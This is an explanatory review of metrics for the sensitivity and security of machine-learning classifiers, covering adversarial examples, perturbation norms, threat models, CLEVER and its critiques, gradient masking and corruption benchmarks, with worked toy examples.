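# Metrics for the sensitivity and security of machine-learning models in mission-critical applications

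## Sensitivity, security and reliability as things to measure

A machine-learning model is a program that derives its behaviour from data instead of from rules written by a programmer. Hospitals use such models to read scans, carmakers to recognise road signs, and network operators to spot intruders. Before relying on a model, an organisation normally measures its accuracy, the share of test cases it gets right. Accuracy does not measure two weaknesses: the model's answer may change when the input changes slightly, and an opponent may search for inputs that make the model fail. Researchers have proposed many metrics for both weaknesses, and it is easy to mistake one kind for another.

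How much this matters depends on the use. IEEE's definition page, *Mission critical systems*, applies the term "mission-critical" to systems whose failure would badly compromise or end an operation's main objective. For example, a navigation error can end a space probe's mission without injuring anyone. An application is safety-critical if failure can also injure people. NASA bases the safety-critical label for software on a hazard analysis. A program qualifies if, for example, it controls a safety-critical function or limits the damage once a hazard occurs.

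### How a classifier works

Many of the measures apply primarily to classifiers, models that sort inputs into classes. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes a classifier as a function F that takes a list of numbers x and returns one score per class. For a greyscale image, the numbers are pixel brightnesses between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The network first computes raw scores, called logits, then softmax, the final step, converts them into positive numbers that add to 1. The classifier chooses the class with the highest score.

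A toy case makes this concrete. Suppose a camera has three pixels and a classifier must choose between "clear" and "obstacle". It computes

$$s(x) = 3x_1 + 0x_2 - 4x_3 + 2.05$$

and answers "clear" whenever s is positive. For the image x = (0.50, 0.20, 0.80) the score is 0.35, so the answer is "clear".

The numbers 3, 0, −4 and 2.05 are the model's parameters, and training is the process of finding them. *SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), a survey of machine-learning security, gives the standard account. Developers collect inputs with known labels, and a learning algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, a number that grows as the predictions move away from the labels. The developers then compute accuracy on a test set that the algorithm did not use in training.

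A gradient gives the rate at which a quantity changes as each of its variables increases on its own. Training typically uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, with the inputs held fixed. If the parameters are held fixed instead, the gradient with respect to the input shows how to change each pixel to increase the loss. In the toy case, the gradient of the score is (3, 0, −4), so brightening the third pixel by 0.01 lowers the score by 0.04, and changing the second pixel has no effect.

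### Why test accuracy misses small changes

The best-known demonstration uses a photograph of a panda. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, took GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, and computed the gradient of its loss with respect to the pixels. They kept only the sign of each slope and moved every pixel value by 0.007 in the direction that raised the loss:

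$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L)$$

The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes how altering a photograph by a step of 0.007 changed a network's answer from "panda" to "gibbon". That step corresponds to the smallest bit of an ordinary 8-bit image, so people cannot see the difference. The altered photograph is an adversarial example, an input that someone has changed on purpose, usually slightly, so that the model gets it wrong.

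Goodfellow and colleagues explain the effect as the sum of many small changes. If a linear model has n inputs and its weights have an average size of m, shifting every input by ε in the worst direction moves the score by εmn. The change in the score grows with the number of inputs even though no input changes by more than ε, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. The argument is exact for a linear model. They argue that deep networks fail for much the same reason, because they behave almost linearly over short distances. Their classifier for telling handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on ordinary test images and 99% once they shifted the pixels by 0.25, which left the digits readable to people.

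The model was 98.4% accurate on that task yet failed almost completely on nearby inputs. Papernot and colleagues explain that accuracy estimates an average over the inputs that the data source tends to produce, so a model can be badly wrong on inputs that almost never occur while barely affecting the average. An attacker can choose exactly those inputs. Even without an attacker, the average can stop reflecting the model's performance because, as Mądry and Kolter point out in *Adversarial Robustness*, the inputs in real use do not follow the same distribution as the training data.

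### Four properties that are easy to confuse

Sensitivity is how much a model's output changes when its input changes slightly, whatever the cause. In medicine and statistics, the word has an unrelated meaning, the true positive rate (also called recall), and a medical AI paper can easily use both. *Using machine learning metrics to provide deeper insights into the performance* (2026) gives the formula for the true positive rate as TP/(TP + FN), true positives divided by all actual positives. A model that flags 90 of 100 tumours in a set of scans has a sensitivity of 90% in the medical sense, where higher is better. The same model may also be highly sensitive to small changes in the scans, which is usually bad.

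Security is how well a model withstands deliberate attempts to make it fail, extract data from it or copy it. Robustness is broader. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) defines it as keeping specified acceptable behaviour when relevant inputs or operating conditions change. These changes include both attacks and natural changes such as blur or a degrading sensor. The paper stresses that robustness is specific to a condition, so a test with noise does not establish robustness to fog. A usable claim of robustness therefore has to name the system, the change and the pass mark.

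An item is reliable if it performs as required, without failure, for a given period and under given conditions. Engineers usually express reliability as a probability. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) takes this definition from an international standard, and is part of a framework that the US standards institute is now revising.

A system can have one of these properties and lack another. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) considers a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault. If failures occur at random, the system may be reliable enough for most purposes, but an attacker who finds an input that causes the failure can submit it every time. Conversely, a road-sign reader could resist every tiny change to its pixels and still be unreliable because its lens ices over each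 winter.

### Measuring the size of a change

A perturbation is a change made to an input, and a norm is a rule for giving it a size. Carlini and Wagner list the three norms that attack research mostly uses. L0 counts how many values change. L2 is the ordinary straight-line length. L-infinity is the largest change to any single value. L1, the sum of the absolute changes, belongs to the same family, which for p of 1 or more has the general form

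$$\|v\|_p = \left(\sum_i |v_i|^p\right)^{1/p}$$

Here are three perturbations of the toy image, which had a score of 0.35 to begin with.

| Change to the three pixels | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.03, 0, +0.04) | 2 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| (0, 0, +0.05) | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| (−0.04, +0.04, +0.04) | 3 | 0.12 | 0.069 | 0.04 | 0.07 |

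Which change is smallest depends on the norm. A perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change that a test allows. A budget of 0.04 in L-infinity allows the first and third changes but not the second, while a budget of 0.05 in L2 allows the first two but not the third. The pixel scale also matters, because some papers measure pixels from 0 to 1 and others from 0 to 255. The number of inputs matters too, since changing all 150,528 values of a colour image by 0.007 each gives an L2 length of about 2.7.

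Robustness in one norm does not carry over to another. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) reports work by Croce and Hein in which networks defended against L-infinity changes did worse against L0 changes than networks with no defence. For some inputs, a norm is the wrong measure altogether. An attacker who disguises malware does not care how many bytes change, as long as the program still does its damage. Carlini and colleagues accept that norm-based limits on changes match real threats poorly. They defend these limits because a model that fails against small, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too, although passing does not show that it will withstand them. This argument seems right for images, but is less obviously right where the attacker cannot set the model's inputs directly.

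### Threat models

A threat model is the set of assumptions about what an attacker wants, can do and knows. Carlini and colleagues argue that without one, a claim of security is either impossible to refute or trivially false, since an attacker with no limits could rewrite the machine-learning model.

Attacks can be classified by how much the attacker knows about the system. In its taxonomy, NIST (2025) defines white-box attackers as those with full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data, and black-box attackers as those with little or none, who may still be able to send queries and read the answers. Grey-box attackers fall in between. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds a no-box level, with no knowledge and no direct access, and describes white-box testing as the most common choice because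 it permits the strongest attacks. White-box testing is relevant even to a model whose owner keeps it secret, because secrecy gives limited protection. As Carlini and Wagner note, an attacker can train a substitute model on the target's answers, attack the substitute, and use the resulting inputs against the target.

NIST also sorts attacks by when they happen and what they are after:

- Evasion attacks alter the inputs of a finished model, as with the panda.
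- Poisoning attacks tamper with the training data or with the model itself. A backdoor attack plants a trigger during training and shows it to the model later.
- Privacy attacks draw out information about the training data, for example whether a given patient's record was in it.
- Model extraction attacks recover information about the model, such as its architecture or parameters.
- Availability attacks make the service slow or useless for everyone else.

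Each type of attack has its own definition of success. In evasion research, the usual score is the attack success rate. *Optimizing Information Loss Towards Robust Neural Networks* (2020) computes it in a typical way, by crafting adversarial examples at a fixed distance from the originals and counting the fraction that the model misclassifies. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns against comparing such rates across threat models. For example, a planted backdoor and a sticker on a road sign pose different risks even if both attacks succeed 60% of the time.

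### Adversarial training

The most common defence is adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial examples during training and train the model to label them correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on each original image and the loss on its altered version, and regenerated the altered versions as the model changed. On handwritten digits, the error rate on adversarial examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. When they trained with random noise of the same maximum size as a control, the error rate was 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the type of noise. Random changes mostly cancel out, so they teach the model little about the direction of change that most increases its error.

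Their model's error on ordinary images also fell slightly, from 0.94% to 0.84%. That improvement has not generalised; NIST lists reduced accuracy among the method's known drawbacks. The 17.9% figure may also be too low, because it counts only the failures found by one quick attack, the same one used in training.

### Upper bounds, lower bounds and estimates

For any input that a model classifies correctly, there is some smallest perturbation that changes the answer. Call its size d. A large d is good. Carlini and colleagues describe two common ways of turning this into a score for a whole data set. One fixes the budget and averages the worst loss that any allowed perturbation can cause:

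$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x':\, D(x,x') < \epsilon} L(f(x'), y)\right]$$

The other averages d itself. Computing either exactly is usually intractable for a real network, so in practice people rely on something weaker.

An attack gives an upper bound on d, the size of the smallest harmful change. If someone finds an altered input x̃ that the model gets wrong, d can be no larger than the distance between x and x̃, or $\|x - \tilde{x}\| \ge d$ in the notation of *How Technology Impacts and Compares to Humans in Socially Consequential Arenas* (2022). A proof that no change below a certain size can alter the answer gives a lower bound. Sampling estimates how often random changes cause harm, rather than the size of the smallest harmful change.

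The toy classifier is simple enough to show all of them beside the true value. With changes measured in L-infinity, moving each pixel by ε in the worst direction lowers the score by (3 + 0 + 4)ε = 7ε. The score starts at 0.35, so d is exactly 0.35/7 = 0.05.

- A clumsy attacker brightens only the third pixel and succeeds at 0.09. This is a valid upper bound, and it makes the model look almost twice as robust as it is.
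- A cautious prover notes that no weight exceeds 4 in size, so three pixels can shift the score by at most 12ε. That guarantees safety up to 0.029, a valid lower bound that undersells the model.
- A tester adds random noise of up to 0.06 to each pixel. About 1.4% of the draws flip the answer, although an attacker with the same budget succeeds every time. A tester who stops after 100 draws has roughly a 24% chance of seeing no failure.

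Weak attacks lead to overestimates of a model's robustness, and weak proofs lead to underestimates. For a mission-critical system, overestimation is the dangerous error, and it has happened often. Defensive distillation, a training method proposed as a defence, cut the success rate of the attacks then in use from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner designed stronger attacks that reached 100% on the same kind of network, which showed that the earlier attacks had missed harmful perturbations. Gradient masking, in which a model's gradients stop being informative, is a common cause of such overestimates.

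For a given test set and perturbation budget, robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because the attack may miss some failures. Certified accuracy gives a lower bound, since it counts only the inputs proven to be classified correctly under every such perturbation. If accuracy under attack is 60% and certified accuracy is 40%, robust accuracy is between 40% and 60%.

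The table lists the main measures. "Upper" and "lower" refer to bounds on the model's true robustness or security, so an upper bound may overstate it and a lower bound may understate it.

| Measure | What it takes in | What it returns | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Lipschitz constant | Gradients sampled around an input | The steepest rate of change found | Estimate; yields a lower bound if a proof caps the rate |
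| Smallest adversarial perturbation found | An input, a norm and an attack | The size of the change that worked | Upper bound |
| Accuracy under attack | A test set, a budget and an attack | The share of inputs still correct | Upper bound |
| Attack success rate | Attack attempts under a stated threat model | The share that achieve the attacker's aim | Upper bound (a better attack raises the rate) |
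| Certified radius | An input and a proof method | A distance within which the answer cannot change | Lower bound |
| Certified accuracy | A test set, a budget and a proof method | The share of inputs proved safe and correct | Lower bound |
| Robustness–perturbation curve | Either kind of accuracy at several budgets | Accuracy plotted against budget | Upper bound from attacks, lower bound from proofs |
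| Accuracy under noise or corruption | A test set and a chosen type of noise or damage | Average accuracy | Estimate |
| Probabilistic robustness | An input and a distribution of perturbations | The probability that the answer stays correct | Estimate |
| Attacker's cost | An attack, with a count of its queries, time or money | The cost of a success | Upper bound on the cheapest attack |
| Success of privacy or extraction attacks | Queries to the model | How much the attacker recovers | Upper bound |
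| Differential-privacy budget | A training procedure and a proof | A cap on how much any one record can influence the model | Lower bound |
| Probability of failure on demand | Trials that match real conditions of use | The chance of failure at the next use | Estimate |

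## Estimates of sensitivity from a model's gradients

The quickest measures of sensitivity need only a model's outputs and gradients, with no search for harmful inputs. Most of them compute some version of the winning class's lead divided by the fastest rate at which a change to the input can shrink that lead. For a linear classifier, this ratio is the exact distance to the nearest input that gets a different answer. For a deep network, it is only an estimate and can overstate that distance, making the model look more secure than it is.

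### The exact distance for a linear classifier

Consider a classifier with two inputs and two classes. Its margin, the winning class's score minus the other's, is w·x + b with w = (3, 4), and at some input x the margin is 2. The predicted class changes at the decision boundary, where the margin is zero. A perturbation δ changes the margin by 3δ₁ + 4δ₂, so an attacker wants the smallest δ for which this sum is −2.

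| Norm | Smallest change that reaches the boundary | Size | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | (−0.24, −0.32) | 0.40 | 2/√(3² + 4²) = 2/5 |
| L-infinity | (−0.29, −0.29) | 0.29 | 2/(3 + 4) = 2/7 |
| L1 | (0, −0.50) | 0.50 | 2/4 |

Under an L2 limit, the attacker's best move is directly opposite to the weight vector w. Under an L-infinity limit, the attacker can change both inputs by the full amount, so both weights contribute to the change in output. Under an L1 limit, changing one input reduces how much the other can change, so the best attack changes only the input with the larger weight.

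The number that divides the margin is the dual norm of w, which is the largest value that w·v can take when v has size 1 in the norm chosen for perturbations. If perturbations use the p-norm, the dual is the q-norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1, and

$$\text{distance} = \frac{w \cdot x + b}{\|w\|_q}$$

The 7 that divided the three-pixel camera classifier's score was also a dual norm.

### From weights to gradients

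A deep network has no single w, because its slope changes from one input to the next. The nearest equivalent is the gradient of the margin with respect to the input. For a model with several outputs, the gradients form a table called the Jacobian, with one row per output and one column per input feature. The norm of the Jacobian at a given input is the simplest sensitivity score, since it measures the fastest rate at which the outputs can change when that input changes slightly. Developers can also train a network to keep this norm low through Jacobian regularisation, which *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) describes as a penalty on the norm that encourages smoother networks.

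The Jacobian norm alone is a poor way to compare models because it depends on the scale of their outputs. Multiplying the linear classifier's w and b by 10 raises the norm from 5 to 50, yet every prediction and the distance of 0.4 to the boundary stay the same. Dividing the margin by the norm of its gradient removes this dependence on scale. *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) calls this ratio linearised robustness. It needs only one gradient per input, but it assumes that the slope stays constant up to the boundary.

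Suppose a network's margin is 2 at the starting point, falls at a rate of 1 for the first half unit of change, and then falls at a rate of 10. The estimate from the gradient at the starting point is that the margin reaches zero at a distance of 2. The margin is actually 1.5 after half a unit and reaches zero at 0.65, so the estimate is about three times the true distance.

A safe calculation has to use the steepest slope anywhere nearby, which is the local Lipschitz constant. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, define it for a function g over a region X as

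$$L = \sup_{x \neq y \in X} \frac{|g(x) - g(y)|}{\|x - y\|}$$

where "sup" means the smallest number that the ratio never exceeds. For a smooth function, L equals the largest dual norm that the gradient reaches in the region. Jordan and Dimakis extend this result to ReLU networks, whose units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, so that the function has kinks. In the example above, L is 10 and the safe distance is 2/10 = 0.2. That is a valid lower bound on the true 0.65, though a pessimistic one.

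The Lipschitz constant L has to be local because the steepest slope over all possible inputs usually gives a bound too loose to be useful, as *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) explains. Even the local constant is intractable to compute exactly for large networks, so evaluators either prove an upper limit on L, which gives a guarantee, or estimate L from samples.

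### How CLEVER works

The best-known sampling method is CLEVER, short for Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, designed it to score any classifier without running an attack. For one input x₀ and one rival class, it works as follows:

1. Define g as the winning class's logit minus the rival's logit.
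2. Draw 1,024 random points from a ball of radius R around x₀ and compute the dual norm of the gradient of g at each.
3. Keep only the largest of the 1,024 values.
4. Repeat until there are 500 such maxima.
5. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima and read off its upper endpoint, â.
6. Report g(x₀)/â, or R if that is smaller.

The user repeats this for each incorrect class and takes the lowest score. The experiments used R = 5.

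The distribution in step 5 comes from extreme value theory. If the maximum of many independent draws settles into a stable pattern after rescaling, that pattern belongs to one of three families. The reverse Weibull is the family with a finite upper limit, which suits a slope that cannot grow forever. Its cumulative distribution is

$$G(y) = \exp\left[-\left(\frac{a - y}{b}\right)^{c}\right] \text{ for } y < a, \qquad G(y) = 1 \text{ for } y \geq a$$

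where b and c set the spread and shape. The endpoint a stands for the steepest slope in the ball, including slopes that no sample happened to hit. For the linear classifier every sample has a norm of 5, so the endpoint is 5 and the score is 0.4, which is correct.

With these settings, each score requires 512,000 gradients, computed in 500 batches of 1,024. On a 2017-era graphics card, one batch took 8.9 seconds for Inception-v3, a large image classifier, so the score for one image and one rival class takes about 74 minutes. Weng and colleagues found that 50 or 100 batches usually gave much the same score.

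### CLEVER scores against attacks and exact values

A true lower bound should never exceed the distance at which an attack succeeds. Weng and colleagues compared CLEVER with Carlini and Wagner's attack on three networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The figures below are L2 distances averaged over 100 images, with a randomly chosen wrong class as the target.

| Network | Distance found by the attack | CLEVER score | Images where the score exceeded the attack distance |
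|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.595 | 0.466 | 23% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.647 | 0.299 | 2% |
| MobileNet | 0.603 | 0.439 | 2% |

On average, the CLEVER scores are below the attack distances, as they should be, and of the same order of magnitude. But for 23% of the Inception-v3 images, the attack succeeded within the distance that CLEVER estimated to be safe. Weng and colleagues note that the gaps between the score and the attack distance were fairly small in these cases. The two measures also rank the networks in opposite orders, but the attack distances are so close together that this may not mean much.

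Some of the results on smaller images were worse. For a simple network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the average L2 score was 0.599 when the target was the second most likely class, but the attack succeeded with a change of only 0.262. This network was smooth and had no defence, so the samples most likely missed the steep regions.

However, CLEVER gave sensible scores for defensive distillation, the defence that Carlini and Wagner broke. On CIFAR-10, distillation raised the L2 score modestly, from 0.072 to 0.130, in line with the rise in the stronger attack's distance from 0.195 to 0.285.

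Jordan and Dimakis checked CLEVER against exact local Lipschitz constants, which they computed for networks with a few dozen hidden units. On a network that tells handwritten 1s from 7s, CLEVER's estimate was 37% too low on average, which makes the supposedly safe distance about 59% larger than the true constant would justify. On synthetic data, the estimate was 28% too high. Taking the steepest slope from a set of random samples, with no curve fitting, gave an estimate 42% too low on the digits, so CLEVER's extreme-value step recovered little of the shortfall. The simpler method took a third of a second, while CLEVER took 21 seconds.

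CLEVER's estimates were much more accurate in *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022), which compared its constants with those from a method with guaranteed error limits and found them about 1% low on average. The one exception was an estimate of about 127 at one stage of training, when every other stage gave less than 4. Telling whether this spike was real required the guaranteed method.

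Weng and colleagues proved a result that helps explain why sampling can fail. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the gradient norm takes only finitely many values, each with a probability proportional to the volume of the region where it holds. If the steepest region fills one ten-millionth of the ball, 512,000 samples have only about a 5% chance of landing in it even once, but an attacker may still reach it easily. Weng and colleagues also tested how well the reverse Weibull distribution fit their samples, and for nearly every image they could not reject it. This test provides only weak reassurance because it covers only the slopes that the samples found.

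### Gradient masking

Gradient masking can make a model's gradients tiny, noisy or wrong in direction without removing the harmful inputs, so attacks that follow gradients fail. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, argued that CLEVER has the same flaw because it relies on the same gradients.

The counterexample is a staircase. Take any fragile network g and round its inputs first:

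$$f(x) = g(h(x)), \qquad h(x) = \frac{\lceil cx \rceil}{c}$$

With c = 255, the rounding step h matches the precision of an ordinary 8-bit image and barely affects the answers. But h is flat except at its jumps, so the gradient at a randomly sampled point is almost surely zero. If h is placed in front of the linear classifier with w = (3, 4), an L2 change of about 0.4 still flips the answer, but CLEVER's estimate of the steepest slope is zero, so the score rises to its cap, R. With R = 5, the reported safe distance is more than twelve times the real one.

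CLEVER's theory covers only functions with a finite Lipschitz constant, which a staircase function lacks. Goodfellow makes the constant finite by replacing each jump with a very steep ramp, and CLEVER can still fail because the ramps can be so narrow that its samples almost never land on one. He also points out that every non-constant function on a digital computer is a staircase at a fine enough scale, because computers round numbers. A unit can saturate until its gradient rounds to exactly zero, and CLEVER gives no warning when this happens, so a user who gets a good score cannot tell whether the model is robust or the method has failed.

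### What the reply repairs

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, replied with two additions. The second-order score applies to networks that are smooth enough to have second derivatives. Besides the slope at the input, it uses the fastest rate at which the slope can change nearby. Let γ be the margin, b the dual norm of the gradient at x₀, and a the largest norm of the matrix of second derivatives in the ball. The margin after a change of size ε is at least γ − bε − aε²/2, and setting this to zero gives

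$$\epsilon = \frac{-b + \sqrt{b^2 + 2a\gamma}}{a}$$

again with R as a cap. On a small CIFAR-10 network with random target classes, the second-order score averaged 0.036 and the original 0.049, against an attack distance of 0.264. The new score was the higher, and so more informative, of the two for 24% of images. It does nothing about masking: a staircase has zero slope and zero curvature almost everywhere, so the second-order score also rises to R.

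The other addition, backward-pass differentiable approximation, does address masking. The network still rounds its input when it computes an answer, but the gradient calculation treats the rounding as if it left the input unchanged. For the rounded linear classifier, this recovers the gradient (3, 4) and the score of 0.4. Weng and colleagues tried it on DenseNet-121, an ImageNet classifier, with two masking steps in front. The masking steps no longer raised the L2 score for random targets, which was 0.356 without either step, 0.262 after cutting each colour channel to 3 bits, and 0.278 after JPEG compression.

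Weng and colleagues describe CLEVER as a white-box tool for network designers, and for that use their reply deals with the staircase. The repair requires knowing which component masks the gradient and having a good substitute for it, which is reasonable to expect of a designer but harder for an outside auditor. It does not make the estimate a lower bound or detect masking that nobody suspects. Weng and colleagues themselves say that the score is reasonable "unless backpropagation", the standard procedure for computing gradients, "fails".

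Even a network with no defence can have uninformative gradients. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary models to decide whether a bubble on a US election ballot is blank or filled in. For one of these, ResNet-20, the loss gradient was exactly zero at the first step of a standard attack on all 1,000 bubbles tested. Rounding in the softmax step caused this. If the winning logit leads by 120, the other class's probability is about 10⁻⁵², which is too small for a 32-bit number, so the computer stores the probabilities as 0 and 1. The gradient of the loss is the stored probabilities minus the correct ones, which is zero. The network looked immune to the attack until Mahmood and colleagues computed gradients from the logits.

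This failure could affect any score that uses the gradient of the loss, but it would not affect CLEVER, which also works from logits. Even a small error in the security estimate matters in this application. Mahmood and colleagues calculate that an attack that works 10% of the time could reverse a close race in which many voters leave the contest blank.

There are several ways to look for masking:

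- Compare the computed gradient with the change in the output after a small real step. *DRIFT* (2025) did this for a defended image classifier at three step sizes and found close agreement. The step size matters: in the rounded linear classifier, moving an input by 0.01 each way spans about five stairs and reveals the slope, but moving it by 0.0001 usually reveals nothing.
- Replace the gradient with random noise. *Keep It Real* (2025) found that an attack on one compression-based defence did about as well with noise, which suggests that the real gradient had carried no useful information.
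- Run an attack that does not use gradients. If it beats a strong gradient-based attack, masking is likely. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) found this pattern in only one of the model types it tested.

None of these checks is conclusive. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the field, notes that no single procedure yet covers fixed, randomised, multimodal and agent-based systems.

### The Noise Sensitivity Score

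A third proposal from 2018 applies the ratio of margin to slope along a single direction. *An Explainable Adversarial Robustness Metric for Deep Learning Neural Networks*, by Agarwal, Dong and colleagues, uses the direction of a one-step attack. It divides the gap between the predicted class and each of the other classes by the speed at which the gap closes. The smallest result, called the Noise Sensitivity Score, is in effect the time until the predicted class changes. The paper summarises a data set by the skewness of its scores, where a higher value means a less robust model. On CIFAR-10, skewness correctly predicted that ResNet-18 would make fewer errors than VGG-13 under larger perturbations, even though VGG-13 had made slightly fewer under the smallest.

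The score covers only attacks that keep to one direction, and it becomes less accurate as the perturbation grows. Its values also cannot be compared across data sets. One network had a skewness of 1.2 and an error rate of 94% under attack on ImageNet, while another had a skewness of 3.3 and an error rate of 79% on CIFAR-100.

### Structural gradient alignment

In November 2026, Wang and colleagues proposed structural gradient alignment, a score that uses no distance or margin. It rests on the hypothesis that a robust model responds most to an image's visible structure, such as an object's outline, whereas a fragile one responds to scattered pixels. For each test image, the method takes the model's own answer as the label and computes one gradient of the loss. It keeps only the signs of the gradient, optionally discarding small entries, and turns them into a grey picture. It then smooths this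 picture and the original photograph, marks the strongest edges in each, and measures how well the two edge maps match. The score is the average over a few images, which can be unlabelled and unlike those in the model's real task.

Wang and colleagues tested the score on 38 systems, including image classifiers and models that answer questions about pictures. They split the systems into four pools and ranked each pool by accuracy under a 50-step attack. Their main measure is pairwise agreement, the share of model pairs that the score puts in the same order as the attack; a coin toss would get 50%. With ten images per model, the results averaged over the four pools and two sources of images were:

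| Score | Average pairwise agreement |
|---|---|
| Structural gradient alignment, no knowledge of robustness | 83.72% |
| The same, tuned on models whose robustness order is known | 85.36% |
| Linearised robustness | 74.3% |
| CLEVER | 71.7% |

The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because linearised robustness and CLEVER need a margin between classes. Models that write free-form answers have no such margin, so Wang and colleagues had to improvise a substitute. On the classifiers alone, CLEVER agreed with the attack ranking 81% of the time, linearised robustness 79% and the new score 87%. CLEVER's extra sampling thus gained only two percentage points over linearised robustness, which uses a single gradient.

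The new score did best, at about 96%, in a pool where 12 of the 13 models are ResNets that differ mainly in size and in the perturbation budget of their adversarial training. Agreement was 70% to 76% in the pool of question-answering models, which has five models and so only ten pairs to compare.

Wang and colleagues found direct support for the hypothesis when they shuffled the positions of the gradient values, which destroys the spatial pattern but keeps the values. Agreement fell from 84% to 62%, which shows that the pattern carries information about the ranking. The reason is still unknown, and they say that a general theoretical link between alignment and robustness has yet to be established.

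Goodfellow's objection that an estimate of a bound is not a bound does not apply here, because the score does not specify a safe distance. A defence that masks gradients by shrinking them all by the same factor does not change their signs, so the score stays the same unless the chosen settings discard gradients below a fixed size.

The score can be misleading when gradients are exactly zero. It uses the gradient of the loss, which vanished in the ballot readers and would also vanish with a rounding step. The gradient's edge map is then blank, and the result depends on how the method compares the maps. One option, Dice similarity, counts overlapping edges and gives a blank map a score of zero. Another, structural similarity, compares the maps window by window and gives the maximum score wherever both are empty. A model with masked gradients could therefore score well on photographs with large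 plain areas, such as open sky.

Wang and colleagues argue that influencing the score requires changing the model's structural sensitivity, which may also make the model more robust. The staircase is a counterexample because it changes the gradients completely but barely moves the harmful inputs. Their experiments provide little evidence about such cases, because every model they tested used adversarial training except one ordinary ResNet-50 and the systems that use the ordinary CLIP image encoder. They recommend using the score to decide which models to attack first, so a later attack test can still catch a masked model.

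## Sensitivity to random noise and natural corruption

Dirt, darkness and bad weather usually disturb a camera on a road or a planetary rover more than attackers do. Its operator needs to know how often such conditions change the model's output, which the distance to the nearest harmful input does not measure. Several metrics estimate this frequency, but all of them depend on an assumption about which input changes occur, and a wrong assumption can make a fragile model look reliable.

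### Random noise compared with a chosen change

Take the linear classifier with w = (3, 4), whose margin of 2 puts the decision boundary 0.4 away. Add independent Gaussian noise, which follows the bell curve, with a standard deviation of 0.2 to each input. The margin then changes by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.2 × 5 = 1, because the weight vector has length 5. The answer flips only if the margin falls by more than 2, which happens about 2.3% of the time. For a boundary at distance d and noise of standard deviation σ,

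$$P(\text{flip}) = \Phi(-d/\sigma)$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z.

The number of inputs does not appear in this formula. Suppose the classifier has 10,000 inputs but the same margin and weight length. The noise then has a length of about 0.2 × √10,000 = 20, but it still flips the answer only 2.3% of the time because nearly all of it points in directions that do not affect the score. A change of length 0.4 chosen by an attacker is one fiftieth as long and always flips the answer. If a tester shrinks the noise to that same length, the flip probability drops below 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰.

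The flip rate depends strongly on the noise level. At a standard deviation of 0.1 it is 0.003%, so a tester who assumes 0.1 when the actual value is 0.2 underestimates the flip rate by a factor of about 700.

Whether the errors are independent matters even more. Suppose all 10,000 weights are 0.05, which again gives a length of 5, and a drifting sensor adds the same random error to every input. Each input's error still has a standard deviation of 0.2, but the errors no longer cancel. The margin's standard deviation is now 100, and the answer flips 49% of the time.

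### Mean corruption error

Fog and blur affect neighbouring pixels together, so tests that add independent noise to each pixel can miss the harm they do. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced ImageNet-C to test such effects. It applies 15 types of simulated corruption, each at five levels of severity, to the ImageNet validation images. The types fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital processing.

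Some corruptions are harder than others. Fog, for example, hides an object more than a change in brightness does. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a model's error rates by those of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. If E is the error rate at severity s of corruption c, the corruption error is

$$CE_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

The mean corruption error (mCE) averages the corruption error over the 15 types and is written as a percentage. A lower score is better, and AlexNet scores 100 by definition. In 2019, ResNet-50 scored 76.7, meaning its error rates were on average about three quarters of AlexNet's, not that it misclassified 76.7% of the images.

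A model can improve its mCE just by becoming more accurate on clean images. To separate the two effects, Hendrycks and Dietterich also compute a relative version, which subtracts the error rate on clean images:

$$\text{Relative } CE_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} (E_{s,c} - E_{\text{clean}})}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} (E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c} - E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}})}$$

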